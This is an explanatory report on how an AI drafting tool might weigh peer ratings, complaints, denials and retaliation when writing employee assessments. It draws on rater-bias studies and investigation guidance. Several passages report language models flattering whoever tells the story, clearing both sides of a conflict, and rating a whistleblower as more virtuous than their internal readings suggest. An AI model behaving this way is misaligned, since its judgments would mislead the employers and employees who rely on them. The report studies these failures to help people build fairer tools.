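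Few people cheat as much as they can. In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) had 140 people in groups of five list unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each person then scored all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10, and the highest total won about $50. Only eight people made the purely selfish choice of giving their own list 10 and the others 0. On average, participants gave their own list 7.1 and the others 4.3, and some of that gap may have been honest overconfidence.

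If everyone had been purely selfish, all five players would have tied, each with a 20% chance of winning. But the player with the best list by an independent measure won 38% of the time, and the player with the worst never won. The ratings therefore contained information about quality, even though they came from rivals with money at stake.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this restraint with a model in which winning is worth

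1 − θ × (how much the others think the winner cheated)

where 1 is the value of the prize and θ (theta) measures how much people mind looking like cheats. If θ is above 0, the game can settle into a pattern in which everyone sometimes cheats but better players win more often. The model also predicts more cheating when quality is harder to judge, because a cheat can then pass for someone with unusual taste. In the experiment, telling players that they would later see an independent ranking did not clearly improve the choice of winner, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

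Anonymous feedback protects honest critics from reprisals, but also rivals from embarrassment. An employer can hide a reviewer's name from the person being reviewed and still give it to HR and the drafting tool, so that they can take any rivalry between the two into account.

Rivals in a real company behaved more subtly. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 7,778 ratings from a Chinese professional services firm, where employees rated everyone in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, employees had to rank in the top half of their level in the department and meet objective requirements such as project experience. Colleagues of a different rank rated people who had met the objective requirements 0.17 points higher. Colleagues of the same rank, who were competing with them for promotion,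 rated them 0.33 points lower.

Yet these rivals rated qualified colleagues only 0.06 points lower than people of other ranks did. Most of the distortion came from their ratings of colleagues who did not yet qualify, which were 0.44 points higher than other people's. P.'s comments on R. might likewise look normal until someone compares them with P.'s comments on colleagues who are not candidates. HR could make that comparison, but the drafting model should not search P.'s other feedback without permission.

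The distortion had little effect on the average chance of promotion, which barely changed when Huang and colleagues simulated decisions without the ratings from people of the same rank. Individual chances changed more, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points, which could matter a great deal to someone near the cutoff.

### Combining several raters

One peer's rating is a weak guide, but several together can be a good one. With a reliability of 0.37, a peer's rating is 37% a view that other peers share and 63% noise. Averaging keeps the shared view and shrinks the noise, so the average of *k* independent peers has a reliability of

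0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.63 ÷ *k*)

This gives 0.54 for two peers (slightly better than one supervisor), 0.64 for three and 0.78 for six. Greguras and Robie (1998) found a similar pattern in feedback on 153 managers. Supervisors were the most reliable when there were equal numbers of each kind of rater, but otherwise peers were, presumably because most people have several peers and one supervisor. Greguras and Robie also concluded that employers usually have too few raters.

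The formula works only if the raters' errors are independent. A shared grudge or friendship is part of what the raters agree on, so averaging preserves it. Suppose that 37% of the variation in one peer's ratings reflects performance, 20% reflects grudges and friendships that the whole group shares, and 43% is noise:

| Number of peers | Apparent reliability | Share that reflects performance |
|---|---|---|
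| 1 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

Six members of this group look more reliable than six independent peers (0.89 against 0.78), but the share of their average that reflects performance is lower than for three independent peers (0.58 against 0.64). Adding more members can't raise that share above 0.65. The same problem arises when colleagues copy claims from one another.

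These figures come from numerical ratings, whereas a drafting model mostly reads comments. It can't average a remark about handovers with one about meetings, and turning both into scores would discard the details that make them checkable. The model should still look for comments from people with different connections to the employee, and make clear in the draft when only one person has made a criticism.

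### Weighting by role or by stake

The simplest way to combine these sources is to rank them by role, as Personio does. Employees can know the rule in advance, and a manager can't dismiss a critic by inventing a motive. Conway and Huffcutt's figures support ranking one manager's review above one peer's, but not Personio's choice to rank subordinates' reviews above peers', since a single subordinate's rating is the least reliable of the three. A fixed order also can't adjust for a manager who took over the team last month or a subordinate who watches R. run meetings every day.

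An AI can instead weigh each statement by what its author stands to gain or lose and how well they could observe the person. Huang et al. provide some support for this. They found that department heads' ratings correlated at 0.83 with the average rating from colleagues of a different rank, but at only 0.52 with the average from colleagues of the same rank. A rule that treats all colleagues alike would miss that difference. But colleagues of a different rank probably supplied most of the ratings, which would make their average less noisy and raise the correlation even if nobody had cheated. Department heads can also have interests in the outcome, so a rating that agrees with theirs is not necessarily right.

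This approach needs information that the file often lacks, and someone has to judge how much each stake matters, which leaves room for favoritism. The model could therefore use role as a starting point when it knows nothing else about an author, and depart from it only for a reason that it writes down. It should also choose its witnesses separately for each topic:

| Topic | Who is best placed to know | Stakes to check |
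|---|---|---|
| How R. leads the team | People on the team | Fear of R., or a grudge over a rating |
| R.'s handovers | Colleagues who took over the work | Rivalry or friendship |
| R.'s results | M., alongside the ticket log | M.'s bonus |

### Weighing P., Q. and M.

P.'s criticism is useful where it describes incidents that P. saw. If P. took over R.'s tickets and lists four that lacked notes, someone can open those tickets to check. If P. writes only that R. is "not a team player," the model can leave it out, because vague judgments are the easiest for rivals to distort. If P. never worked with R., the model should ask where P. heard about the handovers.

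The AI should apply the same test to Q.'s praise. Q. needs a reference from R., and R. needs praise from Q., so each can do the other a favor. Q.'s account of how R. helped a new colleague through a difficult week is still worth keeping if Q. was there or the colleague can confirm it. The AI can leave out "a pleasure to work with", along with P.'s equally vague criticism.

P.'s and Q.'s biases point in opposite directions, but nobody knows whether they are equally strong, so the model can't assume they cancel out. "Peer feedback on R. is mixed" would suggest a range of opinion among colleagues, when the only peer feedback in the file comes from a rival and a friend. The model should ask for feedback from a third colleague who is neither. Until it arrives, the draft can report the incidents P. and Q. describe, without an overall verdict from peers.

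Apart from the ticket log, M. may well be the best source in the file on R.'s results. M.'s opinion that R. is ready for the senior post is worth more if M. knows what the post involves and has seen R. do similar work, and less if M. hired R. and has praised that choice ever since, which HR should be able to check. If M. was not at the meeting with S., M.'s general opinion of R.'s temper can't settle what happened there.

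## Complaints and the replies to them

A complaint accuses someone of a particular act and asks the employer to do something about it. It is harder to weigh than feedback, which usually describes someone's work over many months, so other colleagues can confirm or contradict it. A complaint may concern five minutes that only the complainant and the respondent (the person accused) saw. Both have a stake in the outcome, because the complainant wants the employer to act and the respondent could lose a promotion or a job.

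Mistakes also do more harm. If the AI accepts a false complaint as true, R. may lose the senior post over something that never happened. If it dismisses a true one, S. goes on working for someone who shouts, R. may be given a larger team, and S.'s colleagues learn not to complain.

### Which official guidance still applies

American investigators have long used a list of credibility factors published in 1999 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The factors are plausibility, demeanor, motive to falsify, corroboration and past record. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* replaced the 1999 document in 2024, and the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the new guidance on January 22, 2026. The EEOC (2026) stressed that the laws against harassment and retaliation remain in place.

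In a June 2026 article for Florida lawyers, the law firm Weiss Serota concluded that no formal federal guidance on how to investigate was in effect. The firm still recommends the factors because they come from the law of evidence, jury instructions and decades of court practice and do not depend on any agency's policy.

In Great Britain, the public body Acas publishes a Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures, which employment tribunals must take into account. Acas (2026) consulted on a new version between July and September. Taylor, in *Consulting on updates to the Acas disciplinary and grievance Code*, expects it to take effect in 2027, so the existing Code still applies. The more detailed guide, *Conducting workplace investigations* (Acas, 2019), is advice and not law.

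### How investigators choose between two accounts

Weiss Serota's article adds consistency and detail to the EEOC's five factors and puts corroboration first:

| Factor | What an investigator asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Does a witness, message or recording support either account? | Private incidents often leave none |
| Plausibility | Does the account make sense in this workplace? | Depends on what the investigator thinks is normal |
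| Motive to falsify | What would each side gain by lying? | Both sides usually have a motive |
| Consistency | Does the account stay the same on the main points? | Honest memories vary too |
| Detail | Does the account include specifics? | A liar can invent them |
| Past record | Have there been similar complaints or findings? | Says little about this occasion |
| Demeanor | How does the person come across when questioned? | Most people can't spot a liar this way |

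Weiss Serota calls demeanor the weakest factor, since an honest person may be anxious and a liar calm, and says that some investigators ignore it altogether. Acas also warns against drawing conclusions from body language. A model working from a file can't observe demeanor, but a document's tone can mislead it in the same way. It may doubt a true complaint that is angry and rambling, or believe a false denial that is calm and well organized.

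Suppose S. sent a friend a message on the afternoon of the meeting: "R. just screamed at me in front of everyone." Weiss Serota counts a message like this as corroboration, though weaker than a witness. The friend knows only what S. wrote, so the message isn't corroboration in the stricter sense used so far. But if R. gave the low rating a week later, the message shows that S. made the accusation before the rating could have provoked it.

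Several of these factors require someone to ask questions. If the shouting lasted ten minutes according to S.'s complaint but two according to a later email, an investigator should ask S. about the difference before drawing any conclusion from it. The model can point out the discrepancy but can't fairly count it against S. until S. has had a chance to explain.

A model should also not use a rule about liability to decide what happened. Weiss Serota cites *Baldwin v. Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Alabama*, in which a federal appeals court held that an employer need not credit uncorroborated statements that the alleged harasser disputes. That rule helps to decide whether an employer acted reasonably, but as a test of truth it would favor the respondent whenever nobody else was present.

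### Motives on both sides

R. gave S. a low rating, so the complaint could be revenge. But people often put up with a boss who shouts until something else goes wrong, and the rating may have finally prompted S. to report a real incident. A grievance therefore makes true complaints more likely as well as false ones, so it weakens S.'s complaint as evidence less than it may seem. R. may also dislike S., which would help explain both the rating and the shouting.

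Weiss Serota notes that a respondent always has a reason to deny an accusation. R.'s reason to deny this one may be stronger than S.'s reason to make it, because R. could lose the senior post, while S. may gain little beyond an apology.

Weiss Serota lists holding the two sides to different standards as a common error of investigators. An investigator might question one person three times and accept the other's first statement. The same error can appear in a single sentence of a draft: "S., who had recently received a low rating, alleges that R. shouted; R. denies this." Every word may be true, but the sentence gives the reader a reason to doubt S. and none to doubt R. The model should mention both people's motives or neither's.

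Witnesses can have motives as well. Acas gives the example of three employees who report a colleague for taking stock from a warehouse but fear reprisals if their names come out. The investigator, Tayo, finds earlier reports that the colleague and the colleague's relatives at the company had intimidated people, and agrees to keep the witnesses anonymous. Tayo still checks whether any of the three had a reason to invent the story. Acas recommends anonymity only in exceptional cases, because the person under investigation can't effectively challenge evidence from an unknown witness.

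If an investigation can't establish that R. shouted, it doesn't follow that S. lied. Acas advises investigators to consider whether the evidence suggests malice, but usually to give the employee who complained the benefit of any doubt. A model should never call a complaint "false" or "malicious" just because nobody could confirm it.

### When people are believed less because of who they are

The rating could affect S.'s honesty, so discounting S.'s complaint because of it has at least some basis. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes a discount with no such basis. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when a hearer gives a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice about the speaker's identity, such as their race, sex or class. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that Tom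 Robinson, a Black man, could hardly have raped the white woman who accuses him, but an all-white jury convicts him because the jurors will not take his word over hers. Fricker does not count an honest mistake about whom to trust as testimonial injustice.

In an investigation, prejudice can enter through the factors used to judge credibility. If R. shouts only at junior staff, a senior manager whom R. has always treated politely may find S.'s story implausible. An investigator may read one person's distress as sincerity and another's as instability. Someone whom colleagues often mistreat has more reason to complain, so their past record may make them look like a habitual troublemaker.

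Fricker concentrates on people who get too little credibility. The philosopher José Medina has argued that giving others too much is also part of the problem, because credibility is comparative. For example, suppose S. and R. give contradictory accounts. If an investigator raises the probability that R.'s denial is true from 0.5 to 0.7 because R. is senior and well-spoken, the probability that S. is telling the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even if the investigator has no prejudice against S.

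Fricker suggests that hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice should raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility or, if they can't tell by how much, suspend judgment and look for more evidence. A model should suspend judgment and look for more evidence, because adding a fixed amount of credibility for everyone in a group would be as crude as adding 13 points to every woman's self-rating. A builder can also remove names and job titles that have no bearing on the incident, though the investigator will need to know that R. manages S.

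### What models assume about people who report wrongdoing

Xiaoyan Wu of the University of Zurich led two recent studies of the motives that models attribute to whistleblowers. This is a different Wu from the one behind the experiments on credit cards and YouTube sponsorships.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story from an earlier psychology experiment. A physician, Dr. Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, an outside authority or a national newspaper. Two samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated Bauer's motives and moral character on a scale from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b,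 and told them to answer as members of the public of various ages.

The models mostly agreed with people about how the choices ranked morally. They disagreed about why Bauer acted:

| Motive | Models' average rating compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Helping others | 1.13 points higher |
| Duty | 0.70 points higher |
| Self-interest | 0.91 points lower |
| Hostility (wanting to harm or humiliate someone) | 1.07 points lower |

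In the smaller human sample, people rated a Bauer who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 points), but as more hostile (by 0.66 points). All five models rated the Bauer who reported it as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Their hostility ratings changed by −0.38 to 0.49 points.

The models might have represented a hostile motive internally but left it out of their output, since training could have taught them not to speak ill of whistleblowers. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this in November inside one open model, Gemma 4 12B. They used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a motive. They trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions with a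 different reason for the person's action in each.

Wu and Shi then read the model's internal activity at the moment it was about to give its rating, and put both measurements on the same scale. A value of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive. These are the results when Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic:

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
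|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and hostility, the differences between the model's ratings and the internal readings were too small to distinguish from zero, so the probes found no sign of suspicion that the ratings left out. For duty and helping others, the ratings were well above the internal readings, so the model credited Bauer with more virtue than it seemed to represent internally. The probes can miss information that a model stores in another form. Wu and Shi could not look inside commercial models, but four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated the whistleblower as more helpful and less hostile than people did.

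The model mostly stopped giving charitable explanations when the story supplied a reason for hostility. Wu and Shi used another story, about an insurance employee called Stephan, and had Gemma finish the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to." Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5% to 16.3% of people had mentioned hostility when explaining his behavior in their own words. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its answers. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma mentioned hostility in 55% to 93% of its answers. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, it did so in 0% to 7%.

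Neither study shows whether people or the models are right about the motives. Bauer and Stephan are fictional, and the original stories don't include their motives, so people may be too cynical or the models too generous. Both stories also present the wrongdoing as fact, so the studies don't test whether a model would believe a complaint that the respondent denies.

They do suggest a risk in handling S.'s complaint. A model may decide that S. is out for revenge if the file includes the low rating, and may see S. as selfless if it doesn't. Nobody has measured how people respond to the version with the grudge, so 55% to 93% may not be an overreaction. The unfinished sentence also practically required the model to name a motive. Still, the safest use of S.'s entry in the table of stakes is to decide what to check, and the draft should not speculate about why S. complained. Models also tend to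 favor whoever tells the story, as the section on persuasive wording explains.

### Retaliation

Retaliation means punishing someone for complaining or for supporting another person's complaint. A low rating in an assessment is a convenient way to retaliate because it looks like routine management.

A low rating that R. gave S. after the complaint is more suspicious if it departs from R.'s earlier ratings. Another low rating after three years of them would be unremarkable. If R. had always rated S. highly until the week after the complaint, HR should look into it, although S.'s work may really have declined. The builder can have the software flag every rating a respondent gives a complainant after the complaint.

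S.'s assessment needs protection too. If R. supplies notes on S., a model might turn them into "S. has recently had a negative effect on team morale," when the only thing that changed was that S. complained. Someone other than R. should assess S. until the complaint is settled, and the model should not receive the complaint when it drafts S.'s assessment. If the model has to use notes that R. wrote before the complaint, it should give their dates.

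Fear of retaliation can also keep witnesses on R.'s team quiet, so their silence in routine feedback about R.'s temper is little evidence that R. controls it.

### AI in complaints and investigations

Employees increasingly use AI to write complaints. Cochrane, Netherton and colleagues (2026), in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, report that in the UK this has brought more communications, which arrive faster, are more complex and vary in quality. *Stay Neutral with AI-Drafted Workplace Allegations*, from the American HR association SHRM, describes a complainant whose written submission was polished but whose interview was disjointed.

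A gap like that is not evidence of lying. Someone may be upset in an interview, or use AI because writing is hard for them. OIG's *Stay Neutral with AI-Drafted Workplace Allegations* (2026), a summary by the firm whose investigator wrote the SHRM article, advises investigators to find out whether there is a factual story apart from the legal vocabulary. If S. writes that R. "created a hostile and intimidating environment," the model should look for the facts behind the phrase, such as when R. shouted, what R. said, and who was there. If the complaint doesn't include those facts, the model should list them as questions for S., not fill them in.

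An AI may also help complainants by helping them find the right term for what happened, provided that it doesn't supply facts as well. Fricker describes a second kind of injustice, in which people can't make sense of what happened to them, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Carmita Wood, for example, left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she struggled to explain why she had quit, since "sexual harassment" was not yet an established term.

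The California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog's *The Risk of Using Artificial Intelligence in Workplace Investigations* says that public employers should never let AI replace human judgment, that someone must independently verify every summary it produces, and that its conclusions on credibility call for caution. Carrera (2026), a lawyer writing for public agencies, recommends defining at the outset which electronic evidence to collect. That advice also suits drafting tools. A tool with access to everyone's messages should not search S.'s private chats just because S. complained.

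Official rules lag behind the use of AI in disciplinary and grievance procedures. In its 2026 consultation, Acas asked whether its Code or its other guidance should address this use, but did not propose an answer.

The case for letting a model judge credibility is that it might be more consistent than a manager and would not be swayed by anyone's face or accent. But it can use only what is in the file, and the best evidence about a disputed incident is usually something an investigator hasn't yet collected. A finding must also be defensible, and Weiss Serota says that "I believed the complainant" does not meet that standard, because a report must explain the basis for a finding and discuss the evidence against it. The same objection applies when a model writes "S.'s account appears more credible."

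### S.'s complaint and R.'s denial

Acas asks investigators to sort what they have into uncontested facts, contested facts and claims that they can't substantiate. A drafting model can do a rough version of this with S.'s complaint:

| Statement | Basis | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| S. and R. attended the meeting | Both accounts, if R.'s reply confirms it, or the calendar | May state it as fact |
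| R. shouted at S. | S. says so and R. denies it | Attribute it to S. and include R.'s denial |
| R. gave S. a low rating | Rating record | Give it to the investigator, with the date; leave it out of R.'s assessment |
| S. complained out of revenge | Speculation | Leave it out |
| R. has a bad temper | Inference from one disputed incident | Leave it out |

If the draft has to mention the complaint, it could read: "S. has complained that R. shouted at S. in a meeting. R. denies this, and nobody has yet investigated." The wording "concerns have been raised about R.'s temper" would be worse, because it hides that there is only one complainant and presents a single alleged incident as a trait.

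Acas tells investigators to decide contested facts on the *balance of probabilities*, which means asking whether the event more likely than not happened. An investigator can do that after questioning people, but the model has only two documents that contradict each other, so it should not settle the matter. It also shouldn't mention the complaint to the people filling the post just because it can do so neutrally, since even a carefully attributed accusation could keep R. from getting the post, particularly if the other candidates' assessments contain nothing similar.

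It is usually better to keep the complaint out of the assessment and send it to HR, which can investigate before the employer fills the post. Leaving it out and doing nothing more would be unfair to S. and could lead the employer to promote someone who mistreats staff.

Suppose that wrongly stating that R. shouted would do 3 units of harm, and wrongly leaving it out would do 1. If the probability that R. shouted is *p*, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*) for stating it and *p* for omitting it. If those are the only options, the draft should state it when *p* is above 0.75. But if an investigation would find the truth and its burden counts as 0.2 units of harm, investigating is the best option whenever *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.93. At *p* = 0.5, the expected harm is 1.5 for stating the accusation, 0.5 for omitting it and 0.2 for investigating. Even if half of all investigations ended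 without an answer, and the employer then left the accusation out, the expected harm of investigating would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, still slightly less than the 0.5 for omitting the accusation without investigating.

The numbers are invented, but the range widens as the accusation becomes more serious. If both harms were ten times larger and the burden of investigating stayed at 0.2, an investigation would be worthwhile at any probability between 0.02 and about 0.99. A model should therefore not screen out a serious accusation because it seems unlikely.

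It should refer a matter to HR if any of the following is true:

- the alleged act could break the law or lead to disciplinary action
- the two sides disagree about a central fact that the records can't settle
- someone may have retaliated, or a witness may be afraid to speak
- the person who asked for the draft is the respondent or has a stake in the outcome

Ordinary criticism of someone's work, such as P.'s remark about handovers, can stay in the assessment. S.'s complaint meets at least the second condition. If M. asked for the draft, it also meets the fourth, because M.'s bonus depends on the team. Whether it meets the first and third depends on the employer's rules and on when R. gave the rating.

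A referral need not lead to a formal procedure. The draft Code that Acas published in July encourages employers and workers to settle concerns informally where they can, and S. might be satisfied with a conversation and an apology. HR should decide with S. whether to take that route, and the model should not make the decision for them by dropping the complaint or softening it into a comment on R.'s communication style.

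In its online advice on investigations, Acas tells employers to start as soon as possible after deciding to investigate, since people may then remember events more clearly. It also mentions that CCTV footage may have a deletion date. If S. made the accusation in an upward review instead of a formal complaint, the model could process it before anyone reads it. The builder should let the tool alert HR right away, without going through R. or M. or waiting for a manager to open the draft.

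The referral note should include the two documents, the dates of the meeting and the rating, both people's stakes, and a list of who attended the meeting. The list may be the most valuable part, because the file contains only two accounts and other people may have been in the meeting where S. says the shouting happened. Acas gives the example of an investigator, Satnam, who looks into a dispute that about 20 people in a canteen could have seen. Satnam interviews the two people involved and four witnesses, finds that the four agree, and doesn't need to question the rest.

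The note should not include a judgment about whose account is true. Acas' *Step 4* advises employers to give copies of any written evidence to people under disciplinary investigation and to those who have raised a grievance, so both R. and S. may eventually read what the model wrote. The investigator should be someone uninvolved, which rules out M. as well as R. and P. Acas also recommends keeping the matter confidential, partly so that witnesses don't agree on a story. The model should therefore not mention the complaint in any other draft, including P.'s.

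If the employer can't wait for the result, HR should decide whether the people filling the post need to know that an investigation is under way. The question also comes up when employees leave. Clifford Chance's *Workplace Investigations* (2026) discusses new guidance for UK financial firms on what they can say in a regulatory reference about an unfinished investigation.

Once the investigation ends, the draft can report its result if it is relevant to the post. It can accurately say "An investigation found it more likely than not that R. shouted at S. in a meeting", but not "R. shouts at staff", which goes beyond the finding. If the investigator could not decide, which Weiss Serota calls an honest conclusion and not a failure, the complaint should normally stay out of R.'s assessment. The employer can still offer training or monitor how R. runs meetings. Neither R.'s assessment nor S.'s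 should describe an inconclusive result as proof that S. made up the complaint.

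## How persuasive wording changes a model's judgment

An author's stake and knowledge should affect how much a model believes a statement, but the phrasing usually shouldn't. "R. missed one handover in ten" and "R. completed nine handovers in ten" report the same facts, so R.'s assessment should be the same whichever sentence P. chose. To test whether a model is swayed by phrasing, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the facts and the author the same.

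Researchers can measure the effect of who is speaking by keeping a text the same and changing its author. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o-mini review ten scientific papers, each many times under different invented authors. The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when it saw a name and university than when it saw the same text without them, a drop of about a quarter. It also scored papers higher on quality when they supposedly came from Harvard or Stanford than when the same papers supposedly came from two less prestigious public universities nearby. The university's prestige had a smaller and less certain effect on recommendations to reject. In a personnel file, a senior job title above someone's feedback might likewise lead a model to give that feedback more weight, even if its writer had never worked with the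 person being assessed.

### The same conflict in different words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest experiment on wording. It uses 2,939 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each conflict. Two people checked 100 of the edits and agreed that all 100 preserved the core conflict.

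Four other models then judged every version once, giving 129,156 judgments. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. Each model also judged the original text three times, and its most frequent answer served as the baseline. The last column of the table shows how often each model's three verdicts on the original were not all the same.

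| Model | Trivial edits | Persuasive sentences | New viewpoint | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The trivial edits removed a sentence of background, changed a detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% of verdicts that changed is largely within the models' normal inconsistency of 4% to 13%. But the edits may still have had a small effect, because the last column counts a conflict if any of three verdicts differed, while the other columns compare one new verdict with the most frequent of three, which would differ less often by chance.

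Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person," changed 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang changed 21.3%. However, the models used the forum's labels to judge the original posts and plainer ones, such as "at fault," to judge the retold versions. The change in labels may explain some of the difference, since the same study found that models are very sensitive to how someone asks for a verdict.

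The persuasive edits each added one sentence, or replaced one that contradicted it:

| What the new sentence says | Meant to | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator has reacted this way before | Blame the narrator | 12.1% |
| Other people think the narrator was wrong | Blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| The narrator admits being wrong | Blame the narrator | 10.5% |
| The narrator denies doing anything wrong | Clear the narrator | 11.0% |
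| The other person has done this before | Clear the narrator | 10.6% |
| Other people think the narrator was right | Clear the narrator | 9.1% |

Other people's disapproval had the strongest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Open self-justification backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. Among the three sentences meant to clear the narrator, the claim about the other person's past behavior worked best. But together, the three turned 1,404 verdicts against the narrator and 938 in the narrator's favor.

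In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When that question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called him "paternalistic."

The models may have been reacting to what Gemini deleted rather than to the self-defense. Gemini had instructions to remove any statement that contradicted the new sentence, and in one published example it removed "I felt bad for blowing up." A narrator who no longer shows remorse may deserve a harsher verdict.

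Other people's opinions can also be evidence. If most of the narrator's friends thought the narrator had overreacted, that is some reason to think the narrator did. In R.'s file, though, "everyone on the team is frustrated with R." would still be only P.'s statement unless those colleagues confirm it.

Verdicts that blamed both people or neither changed much more often than those that blamed only the other person. Wording therefore matters most in borderline cases, where a manager is also most likely to want help.

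The form of the request affected verdicts at least as much as the story did. On 100 unedited conflicts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system message changed 22.5%. Giving the models only the story changed 55%. Without a request for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers offered sympathy and advice instead. Another model sorted these free-form answers into verdicts and chose "no verdict" more often than human readers did, so the true change may be smaller.

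This matters for drafting because an assessment is free-form text, and a model that would blame R. when asked for a verdict might write only that the meeting was "difficult for everyone." Models that reason at length before answering weren't much more consistent. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on a sample of 1,200 texts when the form of the request changed.

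### Siding with whoever tells the story

In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested models for *social sycophancy*, which means protecting a user's self-image too much. On posts from the same forum where members had blamed the writer, models sided with the writer in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. The researchers also gave models some conflicts twice, once from each person's point of view. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of these cases.

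Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in November with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts through both its consumer app and its API, the connection that software uses. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API.

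The models could only answer that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong. If a model judged that neither person had done anything wrong, it would have to clear both, and those answers would be consistent. But the forum's members had blamed the other person in the original posts, so this is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's 82.3%.

The app also affected how models gave criticism. Claude softened it 31.2 points more often there than through the API. A manager who pastes R.'s file into a chatbot may therefore get a gentler draft than an HR tool built on the same model would produce. An employer's test results for one may not apply to the other.

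In a smaller study, *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at situations in which nobody could know the truth, such as a supervisor who has turned cold without explanation. They wrote 12 first-person prompts and 12 comparable third-person ones, and gave all 24 to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. The replies adopted and built on the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person cases (36%) and 7 of 36 third-person cases (19%). With so few replies, this difference could be due to chance, and only one person coded them.

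Yuan and colleagues' other main result is clearer. Only nine of the 72 replies left the question open. The rest settled on one explanation or gave advice that assumed one, often hedged with words like "maybe." All 18 replies about workplace hierarchies included such advice. Writing "S. may have misread R.'s frustration as hostility" in R.'s file would be the same kind of mistake, because despite the cautious wording it assumes an explanation that neither S. nor R. has given.

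Grammar alone can affect how often a model agrees with a user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's incorrect opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. They agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe," by 13.6% on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. These models were small even for 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but the direction matches Yuan and colleagues' result.

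In most of these experiments, the person telling the story is also the user, but in a personnel file they are usually different people. S. describes the meeting in the first person, but M. may be the one talking to the model. If sycophancy depends on who the user is, M. will benefit more than S. A request such as "I've always found R. a bit abrasive; please draft the section on teamwork" could influence the draft more than the same remark in P.'s feedback. Nobody seems to have tested this with personnel files.

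S. and R. can still benefit from telling their own stories. The both-sides results suggest that a model given only S.'s complaint may accept S.'s version, and it could accept R.'s version just as easily if given only R.'s reply. The software should therefore give the model both documents together. A summary should describe both accounts in the same grammatical person, as in "S. reports that R. shouted; R. reports speaking firmly," so that neither of them has the narrator's advantage.

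### Confident and hesitant authors

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mark people down for sounding unsure. They wrote two answers to each of 100 job-interview questions, one confident and one hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems." Seven open models scored the answers from 1 to 5 in simulated interviews of ten questions each.

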